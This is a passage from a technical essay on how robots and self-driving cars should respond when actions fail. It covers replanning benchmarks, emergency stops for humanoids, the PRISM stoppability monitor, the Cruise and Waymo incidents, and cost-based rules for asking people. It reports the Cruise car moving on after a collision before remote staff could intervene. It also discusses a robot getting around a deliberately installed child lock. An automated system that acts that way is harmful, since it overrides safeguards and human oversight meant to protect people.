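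One task was to heat an egg in a microwave that was already in use. Without ADAPT, a planner called CAPEAM tried to open the microwave, failed, and began turning right and left repeatedly. The microwave later became free, but CAPEAM had no record of the failed action and never retried it. CAPEAM failed the task after 797 steps. With ADAPT, it waited, opened the microwave and finished in 206 steps.

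The results across all the tasks with an unusable object are much less impressive. These are the success rates for CAPEAM and another planner, FILM:

| Planner | Familiar rooms, without ADAPT | Familiar rooms, with ADAPT | New rooms, without ADAPT | New rooms, with ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FILM | 0.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| CAPEAM | 2.2% | 4.0% | 1.4% | 3.7% |

Over the whole benchmark, including tasks in which every object was usable, ADAPT raised FILM's success rate in new rooms from 9.3% to 16.2% and CAPEAM's from 19.4% to 21.1%. Part of FILM's gain came from those tasks, so the table is a better guide to how well ADAPT handles unusable objects. FILM dates from 2021 and CAPEAM from 2023, and newer planners might do better with ADAPT.

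Chen and colleagues think the main difficulty is recognising the state of an object. ADAPT's image model correctly classified objects as usable or unusable about 75% of the time. When the researchers replaced it with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, CAPEAM did no better in new rooms than it had without ADAPT. In a separate comparison, where all the scores were higher, CAPEAM succeeded in 6.2% of tasks alone, 27.7% with ADAPT and 46.2% with simple rules given the true state of every object. Better recognition would clearly help, but it would not be enough, because more than half of the tasks failed even when the true states were provided.

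A mistaken diagnosis can also make the robot wait unnecessarily. In one task, the microwave was free but only half in view. ADAPT mistook a nearby dishwasher for the microwave, judged it to be in use, and had the robot wait in front of it. CAPEAM completed the same task without ADAPT.

### Noticing that the plan no longer fits

ADAPT checks only certain types of object. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) uses 108 simulated household tasks to test whether a general-purpose model can spot problems without a special module. For example, a model that has to serve coffee in a mug may find that the mug is dirty, and then that the sink is full, so it has to empty the sink and wash the mug first. At each turn the model writes a complete plan, but the simulator carries out only the first step. The model then gets new images and learns whether the step worked, but not why.

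Most of the models more than doubled their success rates when they received images as well as text, so they were using what they saw to change their plans. According to Microsoft's *AsgardBench* announcement, the models also shared some weaknesses. They attempted impossible actions, such as cleaning a mug that was not in the sink. They also got caught in loops, confused clean objects with dirty ones, and lost track of their progress. These results date from March 2026, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

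All the models did better when the researchers gave them the reason an action had failed. If the feedback showed that the stuck drawer's handle had stayed in the gripper, for instance, a planner could rule out the need for a better grip.

### Reaching the goal in the wrong way

A new plan can do what the user asked and still break a condition the user cared about. For example, a robot told to "put the cloth in the drawer" could put a dirty cloth there, which few people would want. Chen and colleagues therefore count the task as a success only if the cloth is also clean. Similarly, Tupini and colleagues require the robot to leave the fridge closed and the tap off.

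These checks cover only the conditions someone thought to write down, and only at the end of the task. They might not catch a robot that emptied the microwave by taking out someone else's half-cooked dinner.

The stuck drawer poses a similar problem. Feeling for a catch is sensible after a straight pull has failed, and it needs very little force. But if the catch is a child lock, releasing it removes a protection that somebody installed on purpose. A robot that checked only whether the drawer was open and undamaged would still record a success. Before getting around an obstacle, a robot should consider whether somebody put it there deliberately, and if so, it needs a better reason to continue than being able to open the drawer.

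### How many times to try

A robot that keeps finding something else to try may never stop, so it needs a limit. AsgardBench ends a run after ten impossible actions in a row, or when the model repeats an action or sequence more than eight times. Tupini and colleagues chose these limits based on how the models behaved, to give them a fair chance without wasting computing time. The same limits would work poorly in a kitchen, where ten hard pulls could loosen a handle. Calvert's system lets engineers add a counter to any loop and choose how many times it can run, so each action can at least have its own limit.

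The limit should depend first on how likely the next attempt is to work, given the failures so far, and then on how bad another failure would be. In the invented latch example, the chance of success falls to 11% after three failed pulls. At those odds, a robot might reasonably try a fourth time to pick up a sock, but not to pull on a drawer front that could crack.

The robot needs a limit for the whole goal as well as one for each method. If it has five ways to pull a drawer and may try each three times, it could pull 15 times without exceeding the limit for any method. Strain on the handle adds up whichever way the robot pulls. The robot should allow itself more attempts only if it has learned something that makes success more likely, for example that a person who was leaning on the drawer has moved away.

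## When should the agent stop or ask a person?

When a robot has run out of good ways to open a kitchen drawer, stopping is often the safe choice, but some ways of stopping can hurt people. A robot that freezes in the middle of a pull may keep pulling, and a humanoid that cuts the power to its legs falls over. Stopping also leaves other hazards in the kitchen, such as a lit hob, in place.

### Three kinds of stop

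IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a short guide from a maker of robot arms, lists three categories. The last column of the table below adds what each would do to a standing humanoid.

| Category | What happens to the power | Effect on a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately | The robot falls |
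| 1 | It stays on until the robot has stopped, then goes off | The robot stops, then falls unless something supports it |
| 2 | It stays on after the robot has stopped | The robot stands for as long as its balance control works |

In a category 2 stop, a safety system also monitors whether the robot stays where it stopped, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022).

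Cutting the power works well for a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, because the arm coasts or brakes to a standstill. A humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so its safe state depends on the same software that may have just gone wrong. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap".

Holding still can also be harmful if the robot is touching something. If the robot stops while pulling a drawer and the arm's target position is still ahead of the hand, the arm will keep pulling until the controller moves the target back. If the drawer has trapped someone's fingers, the robot also has to ease the pressure, because holding position would keep them trapped. Cutting the power might not free them either, since many arms have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off.

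Ding and colleagues built a work cell to find out how much of a humanoid's emergency stop they could assess with existing standards. A Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, carried one-inch cubes between two workstations. If someone crossed a curtain of light beams or pressed the emergency button, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stand still. The robot also stood still if it lost the connection, and remained still until a person reset the system.

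Engineers can calculate a dangerous failure rate for most of that chain. In a comparable Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machinery, the parts that detect the problem and issue the command have a combined rate of about 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 170 million hours. Engineers can also rate the last part of the Siemens system, a pair of switches that cut the power. The last part of the humanoid's chain is the software that keeps it balanced, and nobody has a comparable figure for that, so Ding and colleagues do not claim a safety rating for the whole system. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to cover self-balancing machines, but it is still a committee draft and will apply to industrial sites, not kitchens.

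### From which positions can a humanoid stop?

Even with the power on, a humanoid robot may not be able to stop safely from every position. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict whether it can stop safely from a given position. Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens collaborated on the system, PRISM, which Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute announced that September in *Knowing Their Limits*.

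When someone presses the emergency button, a separate fallback policy takes over and brings the robot to a standing posture with both feet on the ground and its arms in a default position. For a robot in state x, PRISM estimates

V(x) = P(the robot reaches that posture in time, without a fall, collision or joint-limit violation | the stop begins in x)

and counts the state as stoppable if V(x) is at least some threshold α.

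To get training data, the researchers recorded a real G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. They then loaded individual moments from the recordings into a simulator and ran the fallback policy from each one. If the simulated robot fell or hit anything, they labelled the moment unsafe. This let them collect hundreds of failures without breaking a robot. Most moments were easy to classify, so PRISM repeatedly found the parts of the task where the network made its largest errors, sampled more moments from them and retrained the network.

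Handling objects was more of a problem than walking. The predicted risk rose sharply when the robot picked up or put down an object. In a typical unsafe stop, the legs stayed still but the upper body hit something while returning to its default posture, because the fallback policy did not account for the surroundings. A kitchen robot with the same kind of fallback could drag its arm into the drawer front if it stopped with its hand inside a drawer. It would need a different fallback for such cases, perhaps one that opens the gripper and keeps the arm still.

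On five new recordings from the real robot, PRISM correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. About 35% of the states in the training recordings were unsafe. If the new recordings were similar, PRISM would catch 332 of the 353 unsafe states in every 1,000 states and miss the other 21. It would also raise false alarms for 194 safe states, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would get little done.

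The denser sampling mainly saved data. When the researchers sampled the same number of runs evenly, the network caught almost as many unsafe states (93.3%) and recognised more of the safe ones (77.3%), but it needed 66% more training examples. The labels came from simulated stops, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with the simulator rather than with what would have happened to the real robot. Accuracy on unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7% in a test with higher floor friction, where a sudden stop can tip the robot over the edges of its feet.

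Sun and colleagues argue that PRISM can meet SIL 2, the second of four industrial safety integrity levels, because it caught over 99% of unsafe states when set to a cautious threshold. But that result came from simulation, and at that threshold PRISM recognised only 62% of safe states as safe. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on PRISM, say this kind of monitor gives a probabilistic confidence, not a guarantee that could be certified.

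For now, PRISM is a monitor for a human operator. The researchers would like it to trigger stops by itself, before the robot reaches a state from which it can't stop. It would have to raise the alarm while V(x) is still high, because a stop that starts once V(x) is low is likely to fail.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Stopping should be simpler for a self-driving taxi than for a robot that has to balance, because a car can stand still without balancing. On 2 October 2023, a taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped after hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco, but then it started moving again. Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

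A human driver in the next lane had hit the pedestrian first and thrown her in front of the Cruise car. The car braked, but it hit her at 18.6 mph and its front left wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent traced this second movement to a wrong diagnosis of the collision. The software worked out which side of the car had made contact from the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. By then the pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software was programmed to respond to this side impact by pulling over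 in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this.

The car then met unexpected resistance, like a robot pulling on a stuck drawer. About 3.8 seconds after the impact, its traction control reacted to a wheel that was slipping because the pedestrian's body was holding the car back. Two seconds later, the mismatch between the wheels put the car into a degraded state, a mode meant for malfunctions in the car itself, which made it stop. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to the left side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person.

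The car should have made an emergency stop in its lane and stayed there until somebody had checked around and under it. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman goes further, arguing that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before moving. The car had been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away, lost track of her and then hit something. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

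The self-driving industry calls the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects to the name because it refers only to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way quickly.

Staying put has drawbacks too. The car would have blocked a lane, and a stationary car can still pin someone. When it finally stopped, one of its tyres was resting on at least one of the pedestrian's legs. Even so, emergency responders asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her. If the impact really had been a minor one to the side, waiting would have delayed some traffic, whereas moving on a wrong diagnosis injured the pedestrian further.

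Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles that November. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company said the defect could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a collision. Cruise later said it had updated the software to address the problem. Because Cruise commissioned the investigation and redacted parts of the technical analysis, Koopman advises readers to assume that it presents the company as favourably as possible.

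Household robots may make automatic clean-up movements when they abandon a task, such as closing a drawer so that nobody walks into it. If a robot gave up because something soft was caught in the drawer, closing it could crush a child's hand. After contact it can't explain, a robot should cancel these movements and do nothing except reduce the force it is applying until it knows what it has touched.

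### Deciding when to ask

A robot needs a rule for when it is uncertain enough to ask a person, because one that asks about everything is of little use. Ren, Dixit and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced an influential rule, KnowNo, in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). KnowNo decides which actions are still plausible using conformal prediction, which some failure detectors also use to set their alarm thresholds.

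First, a language-model planner writes a short list of possible next actions and adds "something not listed here". The planner then answers a multiple-choice question about which is best, and KnowNo takes the probability that the model gives each answer as its score. It keeps every option whose score is at least a threshold t. In symbols, the set of options it keeps is

C(x) = {y : f(y | x) ≥ t}

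where x is the situation and f(y | x) is the score of option y. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

To choose t, engineers collect situations in which they know the right action and record the planner's score for that action. If they have 19 such scores and want the set to include the right action 90% of the time, they set t to the second-lowest. As with the detectors, the right action's score in a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores, so it has a 2/20, or 10%, chance of falling below t. For an 80% guarantee, they would use the fourth-lowest score.

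Here is how this might work after the drawer has failed to open. The scores and thresholds (0.15 for 90% and 0.30 for 80%) are invented.

| Next action | Score | Kept at 90%? | Kept at 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull again from the middle | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| Release the catch | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| Fetch a spoon from the dishwasher | 0.12 | No | No |
| Something not listed here | 0.08 | No | No |

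If the engineers require the set to include the right action 90% of the time, two options remain, so the robot asks. With the same scores but a requirement of 80%, it pulls again without asking.

In a task with several steps, a wrong choice early on changes the situations that follow. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences of steps and gives each sequence the lowest score that any of its correct actions received.

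### What the 90% covers

The guarantee is an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks for help. Suppose the robot faces 100 situations, acts alone in 60 and asks in 40. A 90% guarantee allows ten of the 100 sets to leave out the right action. All ten could be among the 60, and then one in six of the robot's unaided choices would be wrong. Engineers who care most about unaided choices should measure the error rate for those separately.

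The guarantee also covers only the choice of action, so the robot can correctly choose to pull from the middle and still lose its grip. If it asks a person, it depends on that person knowing the answer, and someone who has forgotten about the child lock may tell it to pull harder.

For a robot whose expectations have just failed, the most serious problem is that, as with failure detectors, the guarantee holds only for situations like those used to set the threshold. Statisticians call this exchangeability: if the calibration situations and the new one were shuffled together, nothing about their order would give the new one away. Suppose engineers calibrated the planner in homes without child locks, and a family then fits one. The planner might give "pull again" a score of 0.9 and "ask about a lock" only 0.03. One option would remain, and the robot would confidently do the wrong thing. If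 one situation in five is of this new kind, and the set includes the right action in only half of those, overall coverage falls from 90% to

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82

or 82%. The average hides most of the damage, because the robot is now wrong half the time in exactly the situations where it most needs help.

Engineers can reduce this problem by including stuck, locked and broken objects among the calibration situations, but they can't include everything. A different approach is to keep adjusting the threshold after the robot is in use. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues do this in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) for robots whose human teachers correct them only now and then. In simplified form, and applied to KnowNo's threshold, the update after each correction or confirmation would be

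t_new = t − γ × (m − ε)

where m is 1 if the set left out the right action and 0 if it included it, ε is the acceptable error rate and γ controls the size of the step. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers the threshold by 0.045, so the robot keeps more options and tends to ask more often. Each success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel out one miss. The error rate then settles near 10% over time even if the home changes. But this is a promise about the long run, which doesn't help the first drawer that breaks, and the robot has to find out when it was wrong. If a handle works loose a week after a hard pull, nobody may connect the two.

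Other researchers have tried to improve the scores themselves. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac gave the planner a library of examples that explain why a particular action was safe and matched what the user wanted. The planner retrieves similar examples before it scores its options. Combining this method with conformal prediction reduced the number of unnecessary questions. The method would help with the child lock only if the library contained a similar case.

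### What to put in a request

A robot asking for help should name the obstacle, describe what it has already tried, and ask for the one action that would help. If it says only "I could not complete the task," the person has to work out what went wrong from the beginning.

Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation*, designed a way to find that act. Their example is a robot librarian that is fetching a book when a chair and a closed cabinet block its way. The robot has a list of nearby objects, what can be done with each one and whether somebody has already done it. It calculates the cost of its current route, C₀, which is infinite if there is no way through. Then it imagines one change at a time, such as an open cabinet or a moved cart, and calculates the new cost, C₁. The usefulness of each change is

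- a large fixed bonus, if there was no route before and there is one now
- C₀ − C₁, if there was already a route and the change makes it cheaper
- 0 otherwise.

The robot asks for the change with the highest value. If opening the cabinet in front of it would clear its path to the bookshelf and moving the cart would make no difference, it asks someone to open the cabinet.

The researchers generated 1,000 simple grid worlds. In 189 of them, at least one object on the direct route was worth changing. The robot's top two suggestions included 92.9% of the useful changes on average, compared with 82.2% for a method that considered only how close objects were to the route. With eight irrelevant objects added to each world, the figures were 91.4% and 76.3%. These worlds leave out much of what makes asking difficult, since the robot knew the state of every object and had no real people to ask.

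A robot that imagines one change at a time can also miss solutions that require two. If the chair and the cabinet both block the only route, moving either one alone leaves no way through, so each change scores zero and the robot finds nothing to ask for. It would have to test pairs of changes to find the solution.

The same method could work for the drawer if the robot compared what it could do with the drawer unlocked, with its contents rearranged, or with a spoon already on the counter. But the formula has no term for how much effort a change would take or why the object is the way it is. Someone may have closed the cabinet deliberately. So when the obstacle could be a safeguard, the robot should ask whether it may open the drawer before it asks anyone to unlock it.

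A good request in the kitchen might be: "The cutlery drawer won't open. I pulled it gently and then more firmly from the middle, and it didn't move. Is there a child lock? If you don't want it open, I can use a spoon from the dishwasher." This tells the person where to look and that the robot has already tried pulling harder, and it offers an alternative that needs no help. The robot should let go of the handle and move its arm away before it speaks, since the person may respond by reaching for the drawer.

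In a driving simulator, acknowledging unexpected behaviour or apologising for it was not enough to change how people felt about it, and they preferred the system to do something further. Explanations were more effective at making a robot's behaviour seem less unexpected, and spoken and visual ones worked about equally well. For the stuck drawer, then, explaining the delay and offering to fetch the spoon another way matter more than apologising.

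### When many machines ask at once

Each question may take a person only a minute to answer, but the burden depends on how many arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car would sometimes first ask remote staff to confirm that it was making the safest choice.

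According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage sharply increased their requests for confirmation. The requests backed up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo says it had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. The company eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

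The waiting disrupted traffic and emergency services. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reported after a hearing in March 2026 that over 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, people had to go out and retrieve them. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage.

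An outage can quickly produce more requests for help than staff can answer. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five hours, which makes 200 requests an hour. If each request takes a minute, ten staff can answer 600 an hour and will often be idle. If an outage then causes each car to reach six dark traffic signals an hour and ask for help at one in five of them, staff will receive 1,200 requests an hour, twice what they can handle. After half an hour, 300 requests will be waiting, and a new one will take 30 minutes to reach the front of the queue. In practice the queue would grow more slowly, because a waiting car does not make further requests, but that car may be blocking an intersection.

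The staffing level in this example would be generous if the cars ran into trouble independently, but it is too low because they all have the same problem at once. Household robots could also all need help at once after a faulty software update, or when a popular kitchen range comes out with a new kind of latch.

When many cars need the answer to the same question, extra staff would shorten the queue, but it makes more sense to answer once for all of them. Waymo did something like this when it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should prevent many requests, but it also removes a check that may occasionally have caught a mistake. The company's account does not include how often staff had overruled a car, which one would need to know to judge whether the checks were worth keeping.

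### The case for and against remote staff

The Cruise collision is the best argument for having people on call. Remote staff saw the pedestrian on the car's hood in a slightly delayed video, and one of them could see and hear the bumps. Within seconds they understood what had happened, which the software never recognised. Koopman concludes that waiting briefly for remote staff after a collision is worth the disruption to traffic. Such problems are also rare enough that a small team can cover a large fleet on an ordinary day.

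But the remote staff did not prevent the harm, because the car had not waited for them. They also don't seem to have alerted the emergency services; a bystander called two minutes after the crash. Cruise's response team first classified the collision as minor, based on information from the remote staff. A person who connects to a machine in trouble has to work out what is happening from a few camera views, and can be as surprised as any pilot. Koopman would have preferred a safety driver in the car, who could have stopped it from moving again and perhaps braked before the first impact.

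San Francisco officials also objected that the city was making up for Waymo's shortage of help. Police officers and firefighters had moved some of the cars themselves, and in one case Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city. The company agreed that first responders should not have to move its cars. But it would not disclose how many remote operators it has per car or when it would have more, so outsiders can't tell whether it would handle the next large outage better.

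Both companies' difficulties came partly from what the cars did before anyone could answer. The Cruise car moved when it should have waited, and many of the Waymo cars waited where they were in the way. Remote help works best if a machine can reach a harmless position on its own and stay there until the answer comes. That can be hard for a car in traffic, but it is usually easy for a kitchen robot, which can ease off the drawer, open its gripper, back away from the counter and turn off anything it has left running.

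A household robot can also ask the people in the home, though it should not accept permission from a young child. The adults can look behind the drawer front, they know whether the lock is there for a toddler, and they have the right to decide whether to open the drawer. Remote staff may know more about the robot, but they know less about the home, and asking them means showing a stranger the inside of the kitchen. The robot might therefore ask remote staff about its own faults and the family about their belongings.

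The robot also needs a plan for when nobody replies. If a drawer may have a child lock, the robot should leave it shut unless someone gives permission to open it. Meanwhile, it can do other chores and mention the problem when somebody comes home. A robot that finds a pan on fire can't wait for an answer, so designers have to decide in advance which problems justify acting without one, and test that the robot can distinguish them from minor problems such as a missing spoon.

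## How should the agent choose among the responses?

A robot that has a probability for each possible cause of a stuck drawer can compare its responses by expected cost. For each response a, it takes the cost under each cause c, weights it by how likely that cause is, and adds up the results:

E(a) = Σ P(c) × cost(a, c)

It then chooses the response with the lowest total.

### The drawer in numbers

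Suppose again that the cause is friction, a latch or a person leaning on the drawer. We can give each response a penalty, using invented numbers in which one unit is roughly the trouble of one firmer pull that works. Pulling harder has a penalty of 20 if there is a latch, because something may break, and 200 if there is a person, because it may hurt them. Asking has a total penalty of 5, including the interruption. Looking means a gentle test pull and a camera check, with a combined penalty of 2, followed by the right remedy, which adds 1, 3 or 5 depending on the cause.

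| Response | Friction (0.6) | Latch (0.3) | Person leaning (0.1) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull harder | 1 | 20 | 200 | 26.6 |
| Look first | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Ask | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Leave the drawer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |

Pulling harder is by far the worst choice, even though friction is the most likely cause and pulling harder is the right remedy for it. Of the 26.6 units for pulling harder, 20 come from the one-in-ten chance that a person is the cause.

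Suppose the robot looks and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities to 0.974, 0.022 and 0.005, as in the earlier example. Pulling harder now has the lowest expected loss, about 2.4. The 0.005 chance of a person adds about as much to that figure as the 0.974 chance of friction. If the chance of a person rises above about 0.018, asking again has a lower expected loss than pulling harder.

Decision theorists call the saving from learning something before acting the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) traces the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and applies it to agents that can question their users, subtracting the cost of asking from the value of the answer. At the first set of probabilities, the robot's best choice without looking is to ask, which costs 5 units. If it already knew the cause, the right remedy would cost 2 on average. The information is therefore worth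 3, and since looking costs 2, the robot gains 1 by looking. After that, knowing the cause for certain would save only about 1.3 more, so a second look would cost more than it could save.

That gain of 1 holds only if looking always reveals the cause. If the robot missed one in 20 leaning people and then pulled harder, the expected loss from looking would rise to almost 5, no better than asking. The choice depends mostly on rare, severe harm and on whether the robot can easily get information good enough to rule it out.

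In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) worked through a similar choice with measured accuracies. Their simulated robot dropped objects because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. The robot received a penalty of 1 for the right repair, 10 more for a wrong one, and 3 for asking a question. The simulated person answered correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. With these figures, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is right less than about 59% of the time. If the penalty for asking is 6, that threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

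Checking the robot's own sensors was often easier than asking a person. A classifier trained on force data identified the cause of 99% of the drops, compared with 55% for the best image classifier. The gap is partly due to the simulator, which did not show weight or slipperiness in its images. Still, a robot should check its wrist sensor before it interrupts a person to ask.

### A fixed sequence

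Engineers can also decide the order of responses in advance, so that the robot doesn't have to calculate which one to use when something goes wrong. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has three responses, ordered from least to most effort. It pauses, then nudges the arm by about 2 cm, then moves it back to a starting position similar to ones that have worked before. It goes on to the next step only if the camera image still looks abnormal.

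In the first experiment, an arm reached for a door handle while the researchers blocked its view or started it off course. It failed all 20 trials without the sequence and succeeded in 15 of 20 with it. In the second, a general-purpose policy put a toy apple in a bowl while the researchers covered, removed, overturned or shook the bowl. The policy succeeded in 12 of 25 trials without the sequence and 15 of 25 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With no interference, it succeeded in 14 of 25.

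| Step | Door handle: times used | Door handle: successes | Bowl: times used | Bowl: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 | 3 | 37 | 3 |
| Nudge | 45 | 3 | 31 | 2 |
| Reset | 42 | 9 | 29 | 7 |

Resetting worked best, but it always came last, so it also benefited from the time spent on the first two steps. The disturbances in the bowl trials lasted five to eight seconds. If the pause in those trials was as short as in the door trials (four to five seconds), it may have ended before the disturbance did.

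A fixed order is the result of an expected-cost calculation that engineers do once. If each step works independently of the others, the order with the lowest expected cost starts with the step that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost. Resetting the arm at the door worked 21% of the time, and pausing worked 6% of the time. If those rates held in any order, the robot should reset first unless a reset costs more than about 3.4 times as much as a pause.

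The best argument for a fixed sequence is that engineers can test every path through it, and it needs no probabilities. It can also start almost at once. False alarms do little damage if the first step is harmless, which matters because about a quarter of the images that Santhanam and colleagues' detector flagged were normal. But a sequence can't help if the detector doesn't trigger it. Their detector missed some collisions with the handle, and these misses caused most of the remaining failures.

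A fixed order of responses doesn't take into account what is at stake. Pausing would be a good first response to the stuck drawer, since a person leaning on it might move away. But if the next step were to pull harder, the robot would do so even if the person were still there.

### An explicit calculation

A robot that calculates expected costs can respond differently as the stakes change. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tested this on text instructions to robots that were clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. CATWAY estimates the probability of each type, then executes, asks or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected cost. It assigns a cost of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to questioning a clear one. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, CATWAY therefore executes it only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%.

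Derner compared CATWAY with a fixed series of yes-or-no checks and with the judgement of the same language models, prompted with and without the costs. The table gives the average cost per instruction.

| Method | Household tasks | Two new robot settings | Smart-home navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's judgement | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Model's judgement, costs stated | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Fixed checks | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
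| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the six model configurations. It also keeps how bad an outcome would be separate from how likely it is, so if a family with a new baby decides that an injury should count for more, engineers can change one number without retraining anything.

The comparison gives CATWAY an advantage because its rule minimises the same cost that the test measures, and Derner fitted it to 432 labelled household instructions that the prompted models were not given. CATWAY also queries the model 11 times per decision. A rule based on KnowNo's, which uses no costs, did about as well outside the household tasks. The comparison used small models and involved no robot movement.

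Other systems learn or estimate parts of the calculation. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a navigating robot to predict how well it will do alone and with help. *Failing Gracefully* multiplies the probability that a failure will harm something nearby by the severity of that harm, and adds the result to the cost function for the movement. A robot carrying a bottle of hot water past a person would then hold it on the side away from them, in case the bottle falls.

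The severity ratings in that study came from its researchers, who gave some objects a 10 and others a 2. The probability depended on how far the carried object and the things below it overlapped when seen from above. The researchers tested the method on four paths for a simulated arm, running each 60 times with a 25% chance that the arm would drop its load:

| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Observed harm |
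|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.35 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.43 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The method correctly identified the safest and most dangerous paths, but it underestimated the harm on path 2 so badly that path 2 had the lowest predicted total cost. With the observed harm, path 2 would have the highest total cost and path 3 the lowest. A precise-looking total can therefore rest on a poor estimate, although the observed figures are also rough because each path had only about 15 drops.

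### The judgement of a general model

Both a fixed sequence and a calculation require someone to have listed the relevant causes and responses. A general-purpose model can infer from a step stool beside the drawer and a small sock on the floor that a child might be the cause, even if nobody listed that possibility. CATWAY itself gets its probabilities from a language model's answers.

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested this kind of judgement with images from generated videos. In 540 tasks that showed events unfolding, a model had to choose whether to carry on, refuse, ask for missing information, add safeguards, recover by itself or hand over to a person. It also had to identify the risk and propose a workable next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got all of this right in 61.5% of the tasks. It made the most dangerous mistake, carrying on regardless, in only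 3.4% of the cases where it should have asked, added safeguards, refused or handed over.

Models are less reliable at weighing consequences. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) had eight models predict outcomes such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals, then either act on each prediction or pass it to a person. If a mistake is four times as bad as passing the case on, a model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. The study used each model's behaviour to estimate the likelihood of being right at which it switched from passing cases on to acting. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and above 90% for several others. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

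Stating the costs helped most when the model also reasoned longer. With both changes, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Derner's results fit this pattern. Outside the household tasks, models that reasoned and knew the costs did not differ significantly from CATWAY. But the six small open models that Pathak and Krishna tested almost entirely ignored the cost of a question, and three of them asked every time, whether it cost 1 or 10.

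These results suggest that the agent should use the general model to propose causes and interpret the scene, and an explicit rule to make the final comparison. The agent can follow a fixed sequence for the first second or two, before the model or the rule has produced an answer.

### Unfamiliar drawers, disputed costs and short deadlines

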